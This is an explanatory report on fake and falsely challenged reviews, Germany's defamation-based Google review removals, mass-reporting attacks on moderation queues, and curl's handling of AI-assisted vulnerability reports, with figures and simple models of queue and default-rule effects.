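In 2024, Google blocked or removed about one review for every four it published. In 2025, it was closer to one for every three and a half. The counts of published and removed reviews may overlap, since Google removes some reviews after publishing them. Removals grew more slowly in 2025, by 22%, compared with about 41% in 2024.

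According to Google's *Featured protections*, 188 million of the reviews removed in 2024 (78%) were removed for fake engagement. The rest presumably broke other rules, such as those against offensive or off-topic posts.

Reviews on Trustpilot rose by about 16% from 2024 to 2025, while removals rose by 73%. People posted 61 million reviews there in 2024, according to SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*, and Trustpilot removed about 7% of them. In 2025 it removed 11% of an implied total of about 71 million. In its annual report, Trustpilot attributes the increase in removals to new AI models for detecting reviews that break its rules. In its results statement of March 2026, it also attributes the increase to a growing volume of fakes with the arrival of AI.

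A count of removed reviews depends on both how many fakes people submit and what share of them the platform catches, so outsiders cannot work out either from the count alone. If all of Google's 292 million removals were fakes and it caught 95% of fakes, about 15 million got through. If it caught 80%, 73 million did. Google says it blocks or removes over 85% of violating reviews before anyone sees them, but it can only count reviews that it eventually recognised as violations. Even among those, up to 15% of the 240 million for 2024, or 36 million reviews, may have been visible for a while.

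The same totals don't show how many reviews Google removed wrongly. If one in twenty of its removals in 2025 was an honest review, Google deleted nearly 15 million honest reviews and counted them as successes. The wrongly removed reviews likely include honest complaints from new accounts.

Neither company separates its totals by star rating, so the share of accusations among the removed reviews is unknown and may well be small. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 British government study, which found that at least one in ten product reviews on large shopping sites was probably fake and that most of the fakes were positive. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes a market for fake reviews made up largely of sellers and business owners who buy five-star reviews for themselves. Dean, much of whose work concerns extortion, also considers paid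 positive reviews the bigger problem.

The totals don't show how many of the removed reviews an AI wrote, either. The platforms probably don't know, since they can often catch a fake from the account's behaviour without working out who wrote the text. They also have reasons to be careful about what they disclose. Osborne reports that Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in letting fake reviews stay up, though it has made no finding against the company.

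### Competitors as accusers

Nobody, including the platforms, can say for certain which negative reviews are fake. Researchers who want to count them have therefore compared places where faking reviews is easy with places where it is hard.

In *Promotional Reviews* (2014), Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier compared reviews of the same hotels on two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked through it. A bad hotel should do badly on both sites. If a hotel has a larger share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor, false reviews are a plausible explanation, especially if a neighbour would gain from posting them. Small independent hotels have the most to gain, because a chain caught posting false reviews risks the reputation of all its hotels. Hotels next to a small independent competitor did have more negative reviews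 on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia. The researchers estimated the difference at about six extra negative reviews for a typical hotel with 120 reviews.

*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) used reviews that Yelp's filter had marked as suspicious as a proxy for fake ones. These made up about 16% of more than 300,000 reviews of restaurants in the Boston area. Restaurants with few reviews or a recent run of bad ones had more suspicious five-star reviews. Restaurants that faced more competition from independent places serving similar food had more suspicious one-star reviews. The method depends on the accuracy of Yelp's filter. If the filter tends to distrust angry customers with new accounts, some of the reviews counted as fake were honest, though it is less obvious why such mistakes would increase when a competitor opens nearby.

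Both studies cover a time when a person had to write each fake review. Lerman and colleagues looked for the effect of AI by comparing Trustpilot reviews from the seven days before and the seven days after each of ten dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices. They used reviews that Trustpilot had linked to a confirmed purchase or experience as the control group, because AI-written fakes should show up mainly among the unverified reviews, which made up 40% of the total.

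After these dates, the average rating of unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46. The change was largest three to five days after the event, and it was larger for new model releases than for price cuts. Lerman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that businesses use AI more to attack rivals than to praise themselves. Trustpilot had already filtered the data, so they also say the filter may catch false praise more often than false accusations.

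The effect is statistically significant but tiny. Trustpilot received about 8,000 unverified reviews a day in these periods, so an extra 0.34% of them over seven days comes to roughly 190 one-star reviews per event across the whole site. This conversion is rough because the estimate does not weight every review equally. Lerman and colleagues stress that they measure only the immediate response to each new model, not the total amount of AI-written material.

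A more innocent explanation is that better chatbots may encourage more customers with real grievances to ask for a written complaint, which would also produce additional one-star reviews from unverified people. The researchers expected AI text to make reviews of the same company more alike in wording, but they found no significant change. The study is therefore decent evidence that negative reviews changed when new models came out, but weaker evidence that competitors were behind the change.

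Even before the model releases, unverified reviews were about a full star lower than verified ones. Lerman and colleagues suggest that unhappy customers may prefer to stay anonymous and that businesses invite satisfied ones to leave verified reviews. Whatever the reason, a site that counted only reviews from verified purchases would lose much of its criticism, some of it honest.

### Whether the crowd corrects a false vote

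The damage from a false accusation also depends on how later visitors react to it. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), an experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned about 100,000 new comments to receive either a single artificial vote or none.

A false upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. A false downvote also drew some further downvotes, but readers apparently came to the comment's defence and added enough extra upvotes to cancel them. The final scores of these comments did not differ significantly from those of untouched comments.

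This is good news for reputation systems, but it probably applies only in part to reviews of businesses. Voters could read a comment before judging whether it deserved the downvote, but someone choosing a restaurant cannot taste the food before deciding whether a one-star review is unfair. People put off by the review never become customers who could correct it. Prost cites contrary evidence from eBay, where a seller's first negative rating brought on more of them. The experiment also used only one false vote at a time, and ordinary diners will not write the 700 five-star reviews needed to offset 100 false one-star reviews.

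### What text can reveal

To remove AI-written reviews, platforms need people or software that can recognise them, and readers cannot. Meng and colleagues showed 288 British adults 50 reviews of household products. Half were real Amazon reviews, and half were written by OpenAI's o1 model, which was instructed to vary the length and make occasional spelling mistakes. Participants called 35.8% of the AI-written reviews fake, and 34.2% of the real ones. By Bayes' rule, one reader's suspicion therefore multiplies the odds that a review is fake by only about 1.05.

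They did not realize how badly they had done, and rated their confidence at 67 out of 100 on average. Spending longer on a review did not help. As these results would suggest, Osborne found that public awareness campaigns do little against fake reviews.

The seven language models in the same study did worse than chance. On average, they flagged about 9% of the fake reviews as fake and about 17% of the real ones, so a flagged review was more likely to be real than an unflagged one. The models were general chatbots from early 2025 and judged only 50 reviews, so the exact figures should not carry much weight.

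Programs built to detect AI-written text do far better, at least on longer texts. The most recent tests used academic peer reviews. *SAGE (Subjectivity-Aware Generation Estimator)* (Freijedo Aduna, Yaiche et al., 2026) extends an existing detector with a measure of how subjective the language is. When set to wrongly flag 1% of human reviews, the combined detector caught 98.5% of AI-written ones, up from 87.4% for the existing detector alone.

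Scores were lower on a harder test. *PeerReveal* (Li, Duarte and Li, 2026) assembled 5,430 reviews from several academic fields, written with various AI models and methods. Its detector also had to distinguish reviews that an AI had invented from those in which it had only reworded a human's judgement. The detector scored 70.5% on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, about 11 points more than the best earlier detector. Training it against a model that was learning to write difficult examples raised the score to 82.4%.

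AI-written text is harder to detect in consumer reviews than in peer reviews. The average Trustpilot review has 33 words, far fewer than a typical peer review, which gives a detector much less text to analyse. The detector built by Li and colleagues also compares a review's claims with those in AI-written reviews of the same paper, and no equivalent comparison exists for a review of a meal that only the reviewer ate. Even with the same 1% false alarm rate, a detector run on a billion honest reviews a year would wrongly flag 10 million of them.

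Even with more accurate detectors, the main difficulty would remain that a review written by AI is not necessarily false. A woman who lost her deposit and writes poor English may ask a chatbot to help her write a true complaint, while a man in an office who types out 20 lies by hand passes the test. Li and colleagues tried to distinguish invented judgements from polished ones, which is the distinction that matters for accusations, but detection is weakest there.

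Comparing the text of reviews is still useful. Pritchett explains that Google's system looks for reviewers who post the same review on several businesses. This catches lazy attackers with little risk to honest reviewers. A detector can also help decide which reviews in a suspicious burst a moderator should read first, but its result alone should not be enough to remove an individual complaint. Google acknowledges that a fake is rarely obvious from its content alone, and it relies heavily on other signs, such as connections between accounts and sudden changes in the reviews a place receives.

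### Rules on fake reviews in the US and the UK

In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule on fake reviews that covers negative reviews as well as positive ones. It prohibits businesses from writing or selling reviews attributed to people who do not exist or who never had the experience they describe. It also prohibits paying for reviews on condition that they express a particular sentiment, "whether positive or negative", which includes paying someone to criticise a competitor. The rule also protects honest critics by forbidding businesses to suppress negative reviews through groundless legal threats or intimidation.

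The FTC told the New York Times that offenders may face penalties of more than $53,000 for each violation. But the rule placed no new duties on Google, Yelp or Amazon, and Section 230, a federal law, largely protects them from liability for what users post. In the Washington Times, Mike Blumenthal, co-founder of the research firm Near Media, calls the area a "no man's land" because the FTC has so few resources to enforce the rule. An extortionist in Pakistan faces little risk under the rule, although the FTC sometimes works with other governments.

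British law also makes platforms responsible. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose provisions on reviews took effect in April 2025, bans businesses from submitting or commissioning fake reviews. It defines these as reviews that claim to be based on a genuine experience but are not, so the ban covers false accusations as well as false praise. Businesses that publish reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent fakes and remove them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

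The British approach has a better chance against foreign extortionists because it lets the regulator hold platforms responsible, and they are within its reach. It could also make platforms too quick to delete reviews, since they are more likely to be fined for leaving up a false accusation than for removing an honest one. The Act partly guards against this by banning the publication of reviews in a misleading way, which can include hiding negative ones. In Germany, Google removes a review when the business says the reviewer was never a customer, according to the Washington Times, and Blumenthal takes this as proof that Google can act when the law requires it.

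## Removing reviews by defamation complaint in Germany

A business in Germany can complain that a Google review is defamatory. The business is then the accuser, and the reviewer has to answer the accusation or lose the review. Google removed about 1.6 million reviews in Germany after such complaints in 2025, compared with about 450 in the rest of the European Union.

### From complaint to removal

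To request removal, a business fills in an online form and selects defamation as the reason. It does not have to show that anything in the review is false. Google's *Appealing a removed review in Germany* explains that a business can simply claim it cannot verify that the reviewer was a customer, and that most defamation requests rely on this argument.

Google then takes the review down temporarily and contacts the reviewer, who has a fairly short time to appeal, according to Krantz's article for the news site The Local, *How a Google Maps update exposes altered business ratings in Germany*. Google recommends sending a receipt, an order confirmation, an appointment record or photos of the visit, along with the date and a description of what happened. If this convinces Google, the review goes back up. If the reviewer doesn't answer, the removal becomes permanent, and Krantz reports that this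 happens in many cases.

A self-described former Google moderator, in a comment quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, said that Google instead contacts the reviewer first and removes the review only if the reviewer does not reply in time. Google's own figures fit Krantz's version better. Its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) gives a median time of less than a day for acting on legal complaints about Maps, which is too fast for most reviewers to have answered.

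According to the same report, Google received 935,387 legal complaints about content on Maps in the first half of 2025, of which 930,825 alleged defamation. Software handled 616,632 of the complaints, about two-thirds, with no human involved. Google took 919,363 actions because it considered the content illegal. One complaint can lead to several actions, so these figures do not give an exact success rate, but most complaints appear to have succeeded.

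### Why a bare denial is enough

German law lets a company demand the removal of false statements of fact, and of opinions without a factual basis, if they could harm its business. Google's *Defamation Removal Notices in Germany* says the courts have set a "low threshold" for such challenges and generally order a platform to remove the review unless there is evidence that the reviewer was a customer.

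The threshold comes from two rulings by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In 2016 the court decided that a dentist could oblige a review site to investigate just by denying that the reviewer had been a patient. The review gave no details of the treatment, so the dentist could not have said much more. In 2022, in a case about a holiday park, the court extended the rule to reviews that do contain details.

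OLG München's *Prüfpflichten eines Bewertungsportalbetreibers bei Bestreiten vom Behandlungskontakt* (2024), a ruling by Munich's higher regional court, applied this to Google Maps. An anonymous reviewer had written that a plastic surgeon operated on her nose twice, with disappointing results both times. The surgeon told Google only that the author had no experience with the practice. The lower court, LG München I (2024), sided with Google because it expected a doctor who disputes a detailed review to address the details. The higher court reversed that decision twelve days later. It held that Google should have sent the complaint to the reviewer and asked for her side. Because Google had not, the court barred it from showing the review in Germany, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

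The ruling requires Google to ask the reviewer when a business disputes a review, but not to delete every disputed review. Still, removing the review before asking is safer for Google, because it risks a fine if it leaves up the wrong review, while an honest reviewer whose post disappears will rarely sue. Austrian law reduces this pressure to delete. Vesenmayer (2026), a lawyer writing in the Austrian journal *ecolex*, explains that a platform in Austria does not face an injunction for leaving up a post that is not obviously unlawful. The rule is meant to stop platforms from deleting too much out of caution.

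### What the target of a false review can prove

A good argument for the German rule is that a business usually cannot prove that a stranger was never its customer. The surgeon in Munich performed about 300 nose operations a year and told the court that roughly 20% of patients risked needing a second one. By those figures, about 60 patients a year could fit the review, and the surgeon's files could not show that an anonymous author was not one of them. But a real patient could settle the question with one appointment record.

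OLG München added that anonymous reviews make abuse more likely and make it hard for the target to take action against the author directly. It saw no workable way to set different standards for different trades, because a large hospital may know its patients no better than a hotel knows its guests, while a two-room guesthouse may know its regulars very well. A business does have to give reasons if the review itself makes the author's identity obvious.

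The lower court's approach would have protected honest reviewers who described what happened. It would work less well now, because a language model can invent two operations and their aftermath as easily as it can write a one-word complaint. Asking for a document is a better test than asking for a description, although a determined faker may forge the document too.

The German procedure also has the advantage of speed. In Germany, the Philadelphia restaurants that waited more than five days for help could have denied that the reviewers were customers. Most of the false reviews would probably have disappeared within a day or so, because someone who sells false reviews is unlikely to send Google a receipt. Morgenstern and Decker (2026), in *Negative Bewertungen auf Google, Jameda & Co*, an article for veterinary surgeons, warn that even one unjustified review can do lasting damage to a practice.

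### How many removals were justified

Krantz credits the Berlin consumer centre, a consumer advice organisation, with the finding that Germany accounted for 99.97% of the Maps reviews removed for defamation in the EU in 2025. This matches the totals, since 450 is about 0.03% of 1.6 million. But the percentage and the totals may cover different periods. According to PPC Land, the magazine Fast Company published the same percentage in October 2025, before the year had ended, and attributed it to official European data.

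The official data are presumably those in the EU's DSA Transparency Database, where platforms record the reasons for their moderation decisions. Google's own report lists 919,363 removals and other actions in half a year, or about 1.8 million a year at that rate, which supports the total. The report does not break these actions down by country. The European Commission says the database now uses the same categories as the platforms' reports, which should make such comparisons easier.

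The reviews removed in Germany were mostly negative. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Deleting Local Reviews More Than Ever* (2025) reports on an analysis of tens of thousands of business profiles in several countries. Google removed a disproportionate number of positive reviews in English-speaking markets, while in Germany legal complaints led it to remove negative ones on a large scale.

Like Google's worldwide removal totals, these figures do not show how many of the removed reviews were honest. The difference between Germany and the rest of the EU makes it unlikely that false reviews explain most of the removals, since nothing suggests that Germany receives thousands of times as many false reviews as France or Italy. But the difference could also mean that businesses elsewhere have no quick way to remove false reviews.

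Appeals rarely change defamation removals. Google reports that they changed 0.26% of its fully automated ones, or roughly 1,600 reviews if each automated complaint led to one removal. This low rate could mean that nearly all the removals were right, or that few reviewers appealed. Google does not publish how many reviewers appealed against defamation complaints. People who appeal moderation decisions on Maps often succeed. Across all kinds of moderation there, Google reversed about 61% of the decisions it reconsidered after an appeal, but those appeals mostly concern other kinds of removal.

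Reviewers can also go to an independent dispute body. In the same six months, these bodies ruled on 58 disputes about Maps and fully reversed Google's decision in 46 of them. The disputes took a median of 92 days, so the people who pursued them probably had better cases than most, and some of the 58 had nothing to do with defamation. Google reported that it had implemented none of the verdicts against it.

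At least some of the reviews that drew complaints seem to have been true. In a LinkedIn discussion that PPC Land used as its source, one man said he lost a review saying a Munich hotel had no air conditioning when it was over 30°C outside. A Berlin hotel, by contrast, says it reports only reviews that break Google's rules, such as spam, provably false claims and reviews by people who never stayed there. The hotel is cited in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Löschen von Online-Bewertungen*, a July 2026 report by the news agency dpa. In the same report, Steffen Kroschwald, who directs a consumer research institute in Pforzheim, describes a deletion industry in which some law firms and agencies treat removal as a business model. He says reviewers often lack the time or the receipts to object.

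### When nobody answers

Because so many requests go unanswered, the outcome depends heavily on the default rule, meaning what happens to a disputed item when nobody supplies further evidence. A small example, in which all the rates are assumed, shows how much.

Suppose that businesses challenge 1,000 reviews, of which 700 are honest and 300 are false. Among the honest reviewers, 30% send convincing proof in time. The others miss the message, have thrown away the receipt or do not think a restaurant review is worth the effort. Among the false reviewers, 5% send a convincing forgery. If silence counts against the reviewer, as in Germany, Google removes 490 honest reviews and 285 false ones.

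Now suppose silence counts against the business, so a review stays up unless the business proves it false. Suppose also that businesses succeed for 20% of the false reviews and wrongly convince Google that 2% of the honest ones are false.

| Default rule | Honest reviews removed | False reviews left up |
|---|---|---|
| Silence counts against the reviewer | 490 of 700 | 15 of 300 |
| Silence counts against the business | 14 of 700 | 240 of 300 |

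The German default removes most of the honest criticism, while the opposite default leaves most of the false reviews up. If removing an honest review is as bad as keeping a false one, the German default does better only when more than about 48% of challenged reviews are false.

That percentage will not stay fixed, because the default rule affects which reviews businesses choose to challenge. If each complaint costs *c* and a share *r* of honest reviewers reply with proof, removing one honest review costs on average

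*c* / (1 − *r*).

An advertisement in Mittelstand Cafe's *Google-Bewertung nach Löschung wieder online* (2026) offers to handle a review from €49 before tax. At that price, removing an honest review through an agency costs €70 on average if 30% of reviewers reply, and only about €122 if 60% do. If reviews stayed up when the reviewer didn't reply, and 2% of such complaints succeeded, the cost would be €2,450. An owner who fills in the form without an agency spends only a few minutes. Complaining too often also carries little risk, as Google suspended only 67 users across all its services in the first half of 2025 for repeatedly filing clearly unfounded notices.

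Defamation complaints can raise a rating substantially. A restaurant with 80 five-star reviews and 20 honest one-star reviews has an average of 4.2. If it challenges all 20 and 14 reviewers do not respond, those 14 reviews are removed and the average rises to 4.7. At €49 each, the complaints cost €980. To reach the same average without removing any reviews, the restaurant would need about 187 new five-star reviews.

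Complaining is already so easy that AI agents do not make it much easier. The YouTuber known as rewboss, whose video prompted PPC Land's coverage, pointed out that an ordinary script could report every one-star review a business receives. Agents might help reviewers more. An assistant that noticed Google's message and found the receipt in the reviewer's e-mail could raise the reply rate, which would make honest reviews harder to remove.

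### A public count of removals

In April 2026, users began to see a notice on German business profiles showing how many reviews Google had removed in the last 365 days after defamation complaints. The notice uses ranges, from a single review to "Over 250". Google says the notice doesn't affect where a business appears in search results, so any penalty has to come from customers who read it.

PPC Land describes a fried chicken restaurant with 4.7 stars from 3,270 reviews and a notice of over 250 removals. If Google had removed exactly 250 reviews, all with one star, restoring them would lower the average to 4.4. The real number of removals could be much higher, since "over 250" is the highest range the notices use.

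The dpa looked at more than 3,700 restaurants and hotels and found removal notices on almost one profile in three in Berlin, Cologne and Frankfurt, about one in five in Hamburg and Leipzig, and around 15% in Dresden and Magdeburg. About half of the businesses with notices had between 1 and 20 removals, and another 20% had between 21 and 50. A notice therefore sets a Berlin business apart from its competitors only if it reports a large number of removals.

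Businesses have gone to court to remove the notice about deleted reviews. *Hinweis auf entfernte Bewertungen* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a law firm that had three reviews deleted after saying the reviewers were not clients. The firm argued that the word "defamation" in the notice wrongly suggested that real clients had insulted it, and that readers might suspect it of suppressing criticism. The higher court in Munich rejected this in September 2026. It found the notice essentially true and neutrally worded, and thought that readers could compare the number of deleted reviews with the total or with the numbers for other firms. It held that the firm had to accept that some readers might conclude it also attacked fair criticism. The higher court in Cologne had already allowed a similar notice on a medical practice's profile in June.

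Pfitzer now advises businesses to think before each complaint, because one critical but genuine review may do less harm than the notice. Some restaurants told the dpa that they leave bad reviews up to avoid looking as if they have something to hide. This suggests that a visible count can discourage complaints, but the evidence is a lawyer's advice and businesses' accounts of their own behavior. A fall in the number of complaints would be better evidence.

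The ranges weaken the deterrent because a business with 21 removals can obtain another 29 without changing the notice, and one with more than 250 can obtain any number more. The notice is also the same for a restaurant that had 40 honest negative reviews removed as for one that had 40 false reviews removed after an attack. A business under attack can instead report false reviews for breaking Google's own rules. Google leaves those removals out of the count, but they may take longer.

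Google's count of removals also excludes reviews that it reinstates after an appeal. This is fair to a business that made an honest mistake, but it discards the best available evidence of unjustified complaints. If a business denies that 30 reviewers were customers and they all prove that they were, its notice shows 30 fewer removals than if none of them had appealed.

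## Mass reporting of accounts and the limits of moderation queues

Google's procedure in Germany at least gives the accused reviewer a chance to reply. On a social network, users usually report posts or accounts privately, with a few clicks, and the target hears about it only if the platform acts. The report joins a queue, where a moderator or a program decides whether it is justified. Anyone who controls many accounts can report the same target thousands of times.

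### A campaign against Chinese dissidents

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party and others. The status reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, one of which was to report critics' accounts for invented violations.

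One target was Hui Bo, a dissident with about 11,000 followers on X. The user claimed that operators had posted abusive replies to Hui, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of reports that his answers broke X's rules. They wanted to trigger X's automated systems, and the user claimed that X restricted the account as a result. The operators also claimed to have made dozens of copies of Hui's account, so that people searching for him would find those instead.

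OpenAI could confirm only part of this. On 29 November 2025, X was showing a restriction notice in front of Hui's account, and a search for his name brought up several accounts with his name and picture. OpenAI could not confirm whether anyone had sent the reports, or how. X may have restricted the account for another reason, and only X has the records that would show why. The user was also describing the operation's own achievements, and so had good reason to exaggerate.

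The only evidence for two other claims is what the user said. The user once suggested that some false reports included AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence. The user also quoted a security official as saying that operators had forged US county court documents and submitted them to a social media platform to get something taken down. The official said that they had not followed through on this attempt, but that it showed potential.

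A platform can catch fake screenshots of its own posts by checking them against the originals in its database, and it can ask a court whether an order is real. The provocation is harder to handle because Hui may really have written something rude. A moderator who sees only the reported reply could correctly find that it breaks a rule, but would need to read the whole exchange to learn who started it.

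False reports also don't need an audience, because they can succeed if a single moderator or program accepts them. A smear does little harm if nobody reads it, and this limited the operators' other work. In one status update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments.

### How a flood buries honest reports

Take a platform that receives 200 honest reports a day and can check 500. An attacker begins to send 9,800 false reports a day that look just like the honest ones. If moderators pick reports at random, the number of honest ones they reach is

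500 × 200 / (200 + 9,800) = 10.

The other 190 go unread. Doubling the number of moderators raises the number read to 20, but the attacker can undo that by sending another 10,000 reports. Working through the reports in order of arrival is no better, because after ten days the platform would have 95,000 unread reports, or 190 days of work.

Real queues can be this crowded without an attack. Users sent X about 224 million reports in the first half of 2024, according to Digiday's *X brings back its transparency report for the first time since 2021*. In an EU report that probably covers part of the same year, X listed 1,275 people working in content moderation. If they had read every report, working eight hours a day with no days off, they would have had about 30 seconds for each. Programs obviously handle much of this work.

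A mediocre filter helps moderators a great deal. In a queue of 10,000 reports, 200 of them honest, a filter that keeps 80% of the honest reports and 8% of the false ones leaves 944. Moderators who check 500 of those at random will reach about 85 honest reports, compared with about 10 without the filter. But the filter also discards 40 honest reports unread, and an attacker who learns its criteria can write false reports that pass.

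Grouping reports by target works better against an attacker who concentrates on a few people. If the 9,800 false reports concern 100 accounts and the 200 honest ones concern 180 others, moderators have 280 cases to decide instead of 10,000 reports. Even if each case takes one and a half times as long as a single report, the total work is equivalent to 420 reports, which moderators can finish. Once a moderator has cleared a post, the software can attach further reports about it to the closed case unless they contain new evidence.

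An attacker can respond by reporting 9,800 different accounts once each, which brings the platform back to nearly 10,000 cases. A single report does little damage to its target, but the tactic would still suit a fraudster who wants to delay complaints from real victims.

Grouping reports can also hide an honest one. If 2,000 people appear to have reported the same account and one of them describes a real threat, a moderator who reads 20 of those reports at random has a 1% chance of seeing it. Sorting the reports within each case by the post and the rule they mention would make the real threat easier to find.

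### Automatic action at a report threshold

The weakest design automatically suspends any account that receives a set number of reports, such as 50 in a day. The attacker's 9,800 reports could then take down 196 innocent accounts a day without a moderator reading any of the reports. The 200 honest reports, spread over 180 accounts, would take down none. With human review, the attacker would at least have to get past a moderator.

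The attacker pays only for the 50 accounts, which would cost $250 at the $5 that one seller charged for a false Google review. The public cannot see who filed a report, so the attacker can reuse the accounts against the next target unless the platform notices.

Raising the threshold to 500 means an attacker needs ten times as many reports, but it also protects a fraudster with 100 victims. A fixed threshold is unfair to popular accounts too. Someone with two million followers will get 100 reports if one follower in 20,000 is annoyed enough to file one.

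Platforms have a reason to automate moderation, since a violent live video can cause harm before a moderator is free. Software can respond to the video itself, which is safer than counting reports because an attacker cannot change what is in a target's video by reporting it. X wrote that its programs sometimes act without human review, depending on how accurate a model has been in the past. A report count is still useful for deciding which case a moderator should review first. A flood of reports then gets its target an early review, which does no harm if the moderator decides correctly.

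### Weighting reporters by past accuracy

A platform can also give more weight to people whose earlier reports were right. A simple score for someone who has filed *n* reports, of which moderators upheld *u*, is

(*u* + 1) / (*n* + 5).

A reporter's score is the number of their reports that were upheld plus 1, divided by their total number of reports plus 5. A new reporter therefore starts at 0.20, one with 16 of 20 reports upheld has 0.68, and one with none of 20 upheld has 0.04. Adding the 1 and the 5 keeps a single lucky or unlucky report from deciding the score.

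In the flood example, suppose that half of the 200 honest reports come from people with good records, and that the attacker uses new accounts. Moderators who start with the highest scores read those 100 reports first. They have time for 400 more, which they pick from the remaining 100 honest reports and 9,800 false ones, and about four of these are honest. In total they read about 104 honest reports instead of 10.

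Nearly all of the benefit goes to experienced reporters. A newcomer's chance of having a report reviewed falls from 5% to 4%, even though many newcomers are recent victims. Grouping reports by target would help newcomers more, because it shortens the queue for everyone.

An attacker can also earn a good score by reporting obvious spam, including spam the attacker posts from other accounts. After 100 upheld reports, the score is 0.96. If the attacker then files 50 false reports and moderators reject them all, the score is still 0.65, close to that of the honest reporter with 16 out of 20 reports upheld. Platforms can limit this by giving recent reports more weight and by keeping separate scores for different kinds of violation, so that reporting spam doesn't make accusations of harassment more credible. An attacker can still get around these measures by provoking a target and reporting the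 reply, since moderators may uphold the report and raise the attacker's score.

The score measures agreement with moderators, who make mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews social media platforms' decisions. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) includes cases where people challenged a platform for leaving up a post they had reported as hate speech. When the Centre could see the post, it sided with them 70% of the time. The platform's own scoring would have counted those reports as wrong. People presumably challenge decisions that look mistaken, so the usual error rate should be lower, but weighting reports by the score would still penalize some people for correct reports.

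For these reasons, a reporter's score should affect how soon a moderator reads a report, not whether the moderator upholds it. Moderators should also check a random sample of low-scoring reports, so that newcomers can build a record and the platform can estimate its report precision, the share of reports that turn out to be justified.

### curl's security reports

Platforms rarely publish the share of user reports that turn out to be correct. At Tuenti, a Spanish social network, only about 5% of the accounts that users reported as fake really were. The free software project curl, which many programs use to transfer data over the internet, has published unusually detailed figures on reports of security vulnerabilities, which anyone can submit. These reports concern code rather than people, but someone has to check them in the same way.

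Members of curl's security team took from a few hours to several days to assess each security report, and usually more than one person was involved, according to lead developer Daniel Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). The team had seven members and received three or four reports a week. By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, and about 20% of submissions were "AI slop", according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025).

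LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes several remedies that Stenberg tried. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could come back the next day with a new account. Public shaming worked to some degree. At the start of February 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for genuine vulnerabilities, which it had done since 2019.

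The nonsense reports went away, but the total number of reports rose. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the rate at about double that of 2025 and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%. With twice as many reports and three times the share confirmed, there are roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix.

Ending the rewards probably explains only part of the improvement. In Stenberg's informal poll of other open-source projects, more than two dozen reported the same trend, including Firefox and the Linux kernel. They did not all stop paying rewards that winter, so better AI models are the more likely cause. In *ignore the slop* (October 2026), Stenberg says that made-up reports have been practically gone since spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent.

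| When | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% |
| September 2025 | 3–4 a week | |
| April 2026 | about twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| October 2026, at the peak | about 10 a day | |
| November 2026, one AI scan | 45 at once | 11% |

According to Stenberg's newsletter, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, curl received about ten reports a day for a week in October, around 20 times the rate of a year earlier. This overloaded all the key maintainers. A queue can therefore fail even when most reports describe something real. Better detection of false reports would not have helped curl much at that point.

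The maintainers couldn't refuse the reports either, because if curl declines to list a real vulnerability in the public catalogue, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will list it. From 26 October, the project told people to file reports of low or medium severity in public, where outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) estimates that over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. Stenberg accepts that attackers will see these flaws slightly earlier. A social network could not copy this approach, because publishing its queue would spread every false accusation in it and expose the people who made the true ones.

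Another of curl's measures would be easier for social networks to adopt. The project now lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at a time, whether or not they use AI. If a social network limited each account to two undecided reports, an attacker would need 4,900 accounts to keep 9,800 reports in the queue. Most honest users would never notice the limit, but organisations that monitor abuse would need an exception.

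The latest figures come from a scan that the project requested, in which an automated service from Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five (11%), classified 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so the 11% is not quite comparable with the earlier rates.

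Of these 45 reports, 91% identified a real problem of some kind, but only 11% identified a vulnerability in curl. Human reporters often exaggerate too, and Stenberg says almost no one understates a problem. A platform that scores its reporters could likewise distinguish invented violations from real but minor ones that were reported as death threats.

curl also has an advantage that most moderators lack. AI-assisted reports now often include code that triggers the problem, and maintainers can run it to see whether the claim is true. A claim that someone sent threats on another website comes with no such test.

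### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how platforms handle reports. Anyone can send a platform a notice that something on it is illegal, and the platform has to decide what to do. People who disagree with the decision, including those who sent the notice, can appeal to the platform and then to an independent dispute body.

The number of notices has grown quickly. Google's *EU DSA Report* for September 2023 to February 2024 lists 219,497 notices about Google Maps and 469,390 about YouTube. In the first half of 2025, Google received more than four times as many about Maps, nearly all of them defamation complaints, and 741,820 about YouTube. The reports do not show how many notices an AI wrote.

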